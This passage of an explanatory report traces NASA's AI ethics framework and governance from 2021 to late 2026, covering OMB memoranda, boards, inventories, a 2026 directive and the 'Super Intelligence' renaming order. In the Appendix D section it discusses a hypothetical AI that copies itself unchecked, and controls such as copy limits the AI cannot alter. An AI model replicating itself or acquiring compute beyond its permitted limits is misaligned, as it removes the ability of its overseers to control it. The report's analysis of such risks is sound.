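| Union representative | Yes | None listed |
| People from outside NASA | Required | None listed |

The board's members run the offices that build, buy and approve AI, so they have the authority to carry out their decisions, which the advisory group would have lacked. The proposed group would have had 22 kinds of member, from an economist to a librarian, and could easily have grown to thirty people or more, making quick decisions difficult.

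The board reserves no seat for someone whose main role is to question whether a use of AI is ethical or to represent workers whose jobs it might change. Its equal opportunity office does part of this work. NASA also planned to consult other agencies, researchers and consulting firms, but outside advisers have no vote and may not see a project until someone asks for their opinion.

The new registry is closer to what the framework had recommended. NASA planned to load all earlier use cases into it and require each one's contact person to update the entry. Staff would register AI as they developed, tested, deployed and retired it, and NASA would archive expired entries instead of deleting them. The registry would also accept uses that NASA did not have to report to OMB. Under the plan, NASA would encourage these entries, whereas the framework had made registration a duty.

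The plan gives the closest attention to AI that could affect people's safety or rights. The managers and experts in charge of a system first judge whether it could affect either, and the Chief AI Officer's team checks their answer. If the system does not meet OMB's minimum practices, NASA can help its owners correct it on a schedule, consider retiring it or grant a waiver. One team writes the waiver request and another reviews it independently. The Chief AI Officer then reviews the request and decides on it with other authorities, such as the chief engineer. NASA keeps a list of all waivers.

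Unlike the framework, this procedure provides a written record of why NASA accepted a shortfall and who agreed to it. However, the people who build or use a system are also the first to judge its risk, and they have a reason to judge it low. NASA said it would order someone to stop using non-compliant AI only as a last resort, and that the decision could go up to the Deputy Administrator.

The compliance plan calls for "responsible and ethical use" of AI but, like the 2022 plan, never names the framework. Its definitions and requirements come from federal orders, NASA directives and NASA standards, not from technical memoranda such as the framework.

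### Whether principles need enforcement

Critics often object that ethics principles change little without enforcement. An agency can easily declare that its AI will be fair, but keeping to that is harder when a project has to buy better data or delay a release. A manager under pressure can then ignore the advice if nobody checks whether it was followed. NASA's framework is open to this objection, since no reviewer had to approve a project's answers to its questions.

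McLarney and colleagues preferred adding ethical AI to existing project and software reviews to creating new ones, which would have added overhead. They wanted the advisory group to speed up the use of AI as well as guide it. Their approach also suits NASA's AI, which is usually one part of a larger system. Engineers who review a whole spacecraft can better see what happens when its AI fails than a committee that looks at the AI alone. Projects already have to pass these reviews, so they would be under some obligation to follow any principles written into them.

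Events up to 2024 give the objection considerable support. NASA appointed responsible officials, compiled inventories and created a senior board after federal rules called for such steps. Only the framework had asked for the directive, the advisory group and the handbook, and there is no record that any of them was completed. The comparison is not entirely fair, because naming an official is easier than writing a handbook. The workshop and the game also went ahead without any order requiring them. Some of the framework's influence may be hard to see, since NASA's AI lead both helped write it and collected the first inventory.

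A binding order did not guarantee good results either. Executive Order 13960 had applied to NASA since December 2020, yet the first inventory took two years and relied on each person's own idea of what counted as AI. This became public because auditors asked. Enforcement therefore depends on shared definitions, usable records and someone who checks them, as well as a rule.

The audit is weaker evidence against relying on existing reviews. The auditors reported no case in which a software or safety review had missed a fault in an AI system, and they based their warning about cyber risk on earlier findings about IT management in general. But they showed that NASA could not reliably identify its AI, and a reviewer cannot ask the right questions about a system that nobody has labeled as AI.

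The Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence called for a registry and a formal directive to build its principles into existing reviews. For several years NASA followed its advice to avoid new processes, but was slow to change existing ones. In September 2024, NASA still described adding AI considerations to its standard engineering processes as future work.

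## New federal rules and more capable AI, 2025 and 2026

NASA wrote its 2024 compliance plan for OMB memorandum M-24-10, which lasted just over a year. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). Under the new memorandum, agencies are to adopt AI faster and drop unnecessary requirements, but minimum safeguards remain for the riskiest uses. When the White House (2025) announced the change, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. The Federation of American Scientists considers the new memorandum similar to the old one in some ways but more flexible, with more left to each agency.

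### High-impact AI

M-25-21 uses a single category, high-impact AI, in place of M-24-10's separate labels for AI that could affect people's rights and AI that could affect their safety. According to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*, the category includes AI used for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Human oversight does not take a system out of the category, so if a model ranks job applicants and a manager makes the final choice, the agency must still assess the risks of the model's output.

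For high-impact AI, an agency must:

1. Decide whether each use is high-impact, document the decision and track these uses centrally.
2. Apply OMB's minimum risk management practices.
3. Arrange an independent review before an official accepts the risk.
4. Monitor performance, and have a plan to stop using the AI if it falls short, until it complies again.

If the agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must abandon the system. NASA's framework calls for developers to build in a graceful shutdown but sets no conditions under which the agency must abandon a system.

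M-25-21 does not cover AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to develop a particular application for the agency. This is a large exception at NASA, where most AI use cases in 2022 involved analyzing mission and research data. The framework covers research, but it is only advisory.

OMB now says agencies must try to govern AI through their existing processes, so that they do not create more bureaucracy. McLarney and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021.

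### NASA's plans and inventory

Agencies had to publish an AI strategy and a compliance plan by September 30, 2025. FedScoop found about 20 plans and 14 strategies, but could not find both documents for NASA. When asked, NASA mentioned the government shutdown. The shutdown began the day after the deadline, so it could explain a further delay but not why NASA missed the deadline.

There is no record that NASA has published either document since. Technology vendor Carahsoft's June 2026 list of agencies' plans does not include NASA, but it also omits the General Services Administration, whose plan FedScoop had read. NASA had been working on a strategy for some time, and David Salvagnini, then its chief data and AI officer, discussed it in GovCIO Media's *How NASA’s AI Plan Boosts Government Efficiency*.

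NASA's *AI Inventory* web page reports that the agency sent OMB an updated inventory for 2026, and that many of the activities in it were still in formulation or development. In a podcast that NASA (2026) recorded on May 5, acting chief data and AI officer Kevin Murphy said staff had submitted more than 600 examples of AI in "prototype activities".

The most comparable earlier figure is GAO's count of 390 use cases for fiscal year 2022, which also included planned projects. Compared with that count, the number has grown by a little over half.

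Murphy described checks that become stricter as the potential impact of an AI use grows. Research and prototypes with little impact can proceed freely, while uses that could affect safety, rights, resources or significant decisions need more rigorous tests. The tool that counts parking spaces, for example, would now need few checks. This approach is closer to the framework than the 2022 plan's sorting by technical readiness.

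NASA also applies part of the "Explainable and transparent" principle through a rule that AI-generated images must be labeled and must not be published if people could mistake them for real mission photographs. Murphy said staff should also acknowledge when AI helped summarize a document.

Murphy added that NASA does not "really have AI making decisions for us" at present, and recommended keeping a human involved in decisions with serious consequences. He presumably meant decisions by the agency and its staff, because he also described how the Perseverance rover avoids obstacles and plans routes on Mars by itself.

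### Fairness after the 2025 orders

In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion programs. NASA then told grant recipients to stop all such activities their awards required, including training, reporting and staffing considerations. These instructions did not mention the framework, but they conflict with its "Fair" principle, which requires AI to support diversity and inclusion.

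A July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that the models must not favor.

The principle's goal of reducing discrimination still has federal support, since M-25-21 tells agencies to protect civil rights and mitigate unlawful discrimination. Its goal of preventing covert manipulation does not conflict with the orders. But a project lead who answered yes to the framework's question about using AI to "positively support and promote diversity and inclusion" could now be describing work that the administration has told agencies to stop.

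The framework partly addresses this problem, because it also requires NASA's AI to follow federal laws and policies on equal treatment and expects people to resolve conflicts when those laws and policies change. A project lead would have good reason to put current federal policy first, but NASA would still be publishing a principle that its staff could not fully follow.

The meaning of discrimination has also narrowed for programs that NASA funds. In its regulatory agenda, NASA planned to remove disparate-impact liability from its civil rights rule for these programs, and NASA Watch's *Erasing DEIA at NASA* quotes from the final rule. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it, as could happen with the applicant-screening model in the earlier example. The rule is not about AI and does not govern NASA's own hiring, but it moves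 away from the framework's concern with unintended bias.

NASA's AI ethics page still presented the framework on August 24, 2026. The page's diagram of the "Fair" principle lists human resources, government guidance, equality laws and bias, but not diversity or inclusion. The diagram may date from 2021, so the omission doesn't show that NASA has dropped diversity and inclusion from the principle.

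### The September 2026 directive

In March 2025, NASA announced that it was closing the Office of the Chief Scientist and the Office of Technology, Policy, and Strategy, whose heads had been its responsible AI officials in 2022. Both offices had seats as policy advisors on the AI Strategy Board, according to the board's charter (NASA). The board therefore lost two advisors from outside the offices that build, buy and approve AI.

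NASA reorganized its oversight of AI again in September 2026. Cowing (2026), in *Treating Data and Software as Strategic Assets and Accelerating AI*, published a note to staff in which Deputy Administrator Matt Anderson announced a directive with four main changes:

- **Authority:** The chief data and AI officer now has authority over data and AI governance across NASA.
- **Board:** A Data and AI Governance Board makes agency-level decisions. Anderson chairs it, with the chief data and AI officer as vice-chair.
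- **Local officials:** Each center, mission directorate and staff office must appoint a senior official for data and AI.
- **Platform:** NASA will build a searchable home for its significant data, software and mission knowledge.

The directive will also let authenticated NASA users see data by default, unless specific protections such as export controls apply. NASA will enforce those protections when someone requests access. Anderson said staff sometimes waited months for data that already existed elsewhere in the agency, and that more than 1,400 staff suggestions had called for better data infrastructure.

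Easier access to data could help NASA follow the framework. An engineer could compare a model's results with flight data from another center, and an investigator could find the relevant records sooner. But easier access also increases the risk that people will use data for unsuitable purposes. Someone might train a model on another center's measurements without knowing that a sensor had been faulty for part of the period. The framework's requirements to track where data came from, check units and estimate confidence become more important when fewer people have to approve each use.

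McLarney and colleagues wanted a binding directive on AI by early 2022. The 2026 directive gives NASA clearer authority over AI, but Anderson called it "not a compliance exercise" and presented it as a way to work faster and reduce duplication. His note covers security and accountability but not ethics, fairness or the 2021 framework. The new local officials will be accountable for governance in their organizations, but this does not make a named person responsible for each AI system.

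### The memo's three levels of AI

Neither M-25-21 nor NASA's directive sorts AI by how intelligent it is. McLarney and colleagues did, and they based much of their discussion of the future on three levels:

| Level | Definition in the memo | Status in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) | Operates "at less than human ability"; may be faster or better at specific tasks, but does not generalize or understand the larger situation as a human would | All existing AI |
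| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | "Human-level" | Not yet achieved |
| Artificial super intelligence (ASI) | "Surpasses human capability" | Not yet achieved |

The team expected many systems to remain at one level for as long as they were used, as a program that detects craters might. It defined the far term as ten or more years away, or as any large jump between levels, so the far term could begin in less than ten years.

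The definitions do not specify which humans to compare a machine with, or on how many tasks. Experts also disagreed about how to test for human-level AI. The team described the Total Turing Test, which requires an AI's behavior to be indistinguishable from a human's, including emotional or irrational behavior, so a perfectly rational machine that always followed a moral code would fail.

### More care for larger and more connected systems

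Appendix D applies the memo's ethics to more advanced machines. It calls for more rigor as systems gain certain features:

| Feature | Danger | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| One very large system | More flaws | Take more care as it grows |
| Many similar systems connected | Flaws spread, or the whole network becomes unstable | Add rigor as connections increase |
| Different systems connected | Runaway behavior or uncontrolled growth | Take more care even if the systems are dissimilar |
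| Lives at risk | Harm in real-world use | Add safety mechanisms beyond those needed in a lab |
| Ability to copy itself | Copies overload networks worldwide | Provide "damping mechanisms" |
| Ability to copy itself and evolve | In the worst case, copies use up all electric and electronic capacity on Earth | Treat damping as even more important |

Self-copying can become dangerous even when an AI means well. The team thought such an AI might multiply within what it believed were its permitted limits. If a program and all its copies each made one new copy every hour, there would be almost 17 million programs after a day. The memo does not explain what a damping mechanism would be, but one example would be a fixed limit on the number of copies, enforced by something the AI cannot change.

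The appendix also contains a grid that sorts AI by the three levels and by whether it is physically isolated or networked. The six categories range from isolated narrow AI to networked super intelligence. Developers must take more care as either capability or connection increases. For instance, an image classifier on an isolated laboratory computer can do little harm beyond giving wrong answers, but on a network it could pass its errors to other systems or give an attacker a way in.

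The team acknowledged that the grid simplifies how AIs are connected, since linking several AIs to each other inside a physically isolated facility would be less dangerous than connecting them to the internet. The team also suggested limiting an AI's ability to create other AIs or obtain more computing power.

#### Building in ethics early

The team wanted developers to build a code of ethics into AI before it approached human ability. Nobody could predict when that would happen, so the team considered adding ethics later a "high-risk undertaking". The argument is reasonable for developers, but NASA described itself in 2022 as more a user of AI than a developer. When NASA uses a model that a company has already trained, it can test and restrict the model or choose another, but it has little control over what the company built into it.

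#### Treating AI with respect

Appendix D also recommends treating increasingly complex AI with respect, in case AI one day becomes sentient. The team's practical reason was that later systems might resent the mistreatment of their "ancestors", and its moral reason was that humans should not repeat their long history of mistreating one another. The team accepted that many early systems were only tools, but told practitioners to watch for the point at which fair treatment might become relevant.

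The practical reason is weaker because it depends on a later system knowing about its predecessors and caring what happened to them. The moral reason does not depend on this, but the memo lists no signs of sentience for practitioners to look for. It also does not say whether respect could ever limit the testing and emergency shutdowns it requires elsewhere.

The appendix also considers people who merge with machines. AI implants might help astronauts survive long flights but could make it harder for them to return to life on Earth.

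### Whether one ladder fits current AI

The claim that AI does not generalize is no longer true. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The same kind of model can also write software, translate text and summarize documents. AI has advanced considerably since July 2025.

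NASA's own use of AI has also changed. Murphy said in May 2026 that a deep learning model trained to find burn scars in satellite images could once do only that. Newer models can also find farmland and buildings, which used to require separate models.

A model can outperform most people at difficult mathematics and still need supervision for a routine office task. Murphy, for example, warned staff against letting a chatbot answer all their email, because they could not know what it would write.

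Current general-purpose models do not fit the memo's definition of ANI, because they generalize. Whether they count as AGI depends on which tasks someone chooses and how reliable the models must be. The memo's scale combines how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them, and two separate scales would describe current models better.

The difficulty matters most for the memo's statement that humans must remain in charge "at the current state of AI". A model with uneven abilities could pass one test of human ability and fail another, so NASA would have no clear point at which to reconsider the requirement.

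Most of the features in Appendix D are easier to apply, because an engineer can check whether a system connects to a network, can copy itself or puts lives at risk without first deciding how intelligent it is. These features could also supplement M-25-21, whose research exemption might exclude a very capable system with network access from OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI. NASA's ordinary security rules would still apply to such a system.

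### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their websites, reports, policy documents and correspondence. The new term is almost the same as "Artificial Super Intelligence", McLarney and colleagues' name for their highest level, but its meaning is much broader.

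Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition. Super Intelligence covers all technologies that an existing law defines as AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by humans. The label therefore gives no information about a system's ability or risk:

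| Example | Level in the 2021 memo | High-impact under M-25-21? | "Super Intelligence" under the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition that counts parking spaces | ANI | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Model that screens job applicants | ANI | Probably | Yes |
| General-purpose language model used in basic research | Unclear | Exempt | Yes |
| Future system that surpasses humans at everything | ASI | Depends on its use | Yes |

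A reader who knows the new federal term could wrongly conclude that the memo's warnings about super intelligence apply to the parking tool. It would be worse if people got so used to seeing "Super Intelligence" on ordinary software that they overlooked a warning about a system that actually exceeds human ability.

The name change does not by itself alter what NASA has to report or control. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain the same for now. NASA has begun to adopt the term. It has retitled its public explainer on AI, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), and says in a notice on the page that it is updating its communications. Other agencies use both terms, sometimes on the same page, as Giella found at the State Department.

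A new legal definition may follow. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to draft one. Giella's December 6 article still used the order's original definition and mentioned no replacement. The adviser may have finished a draft without publishing it.
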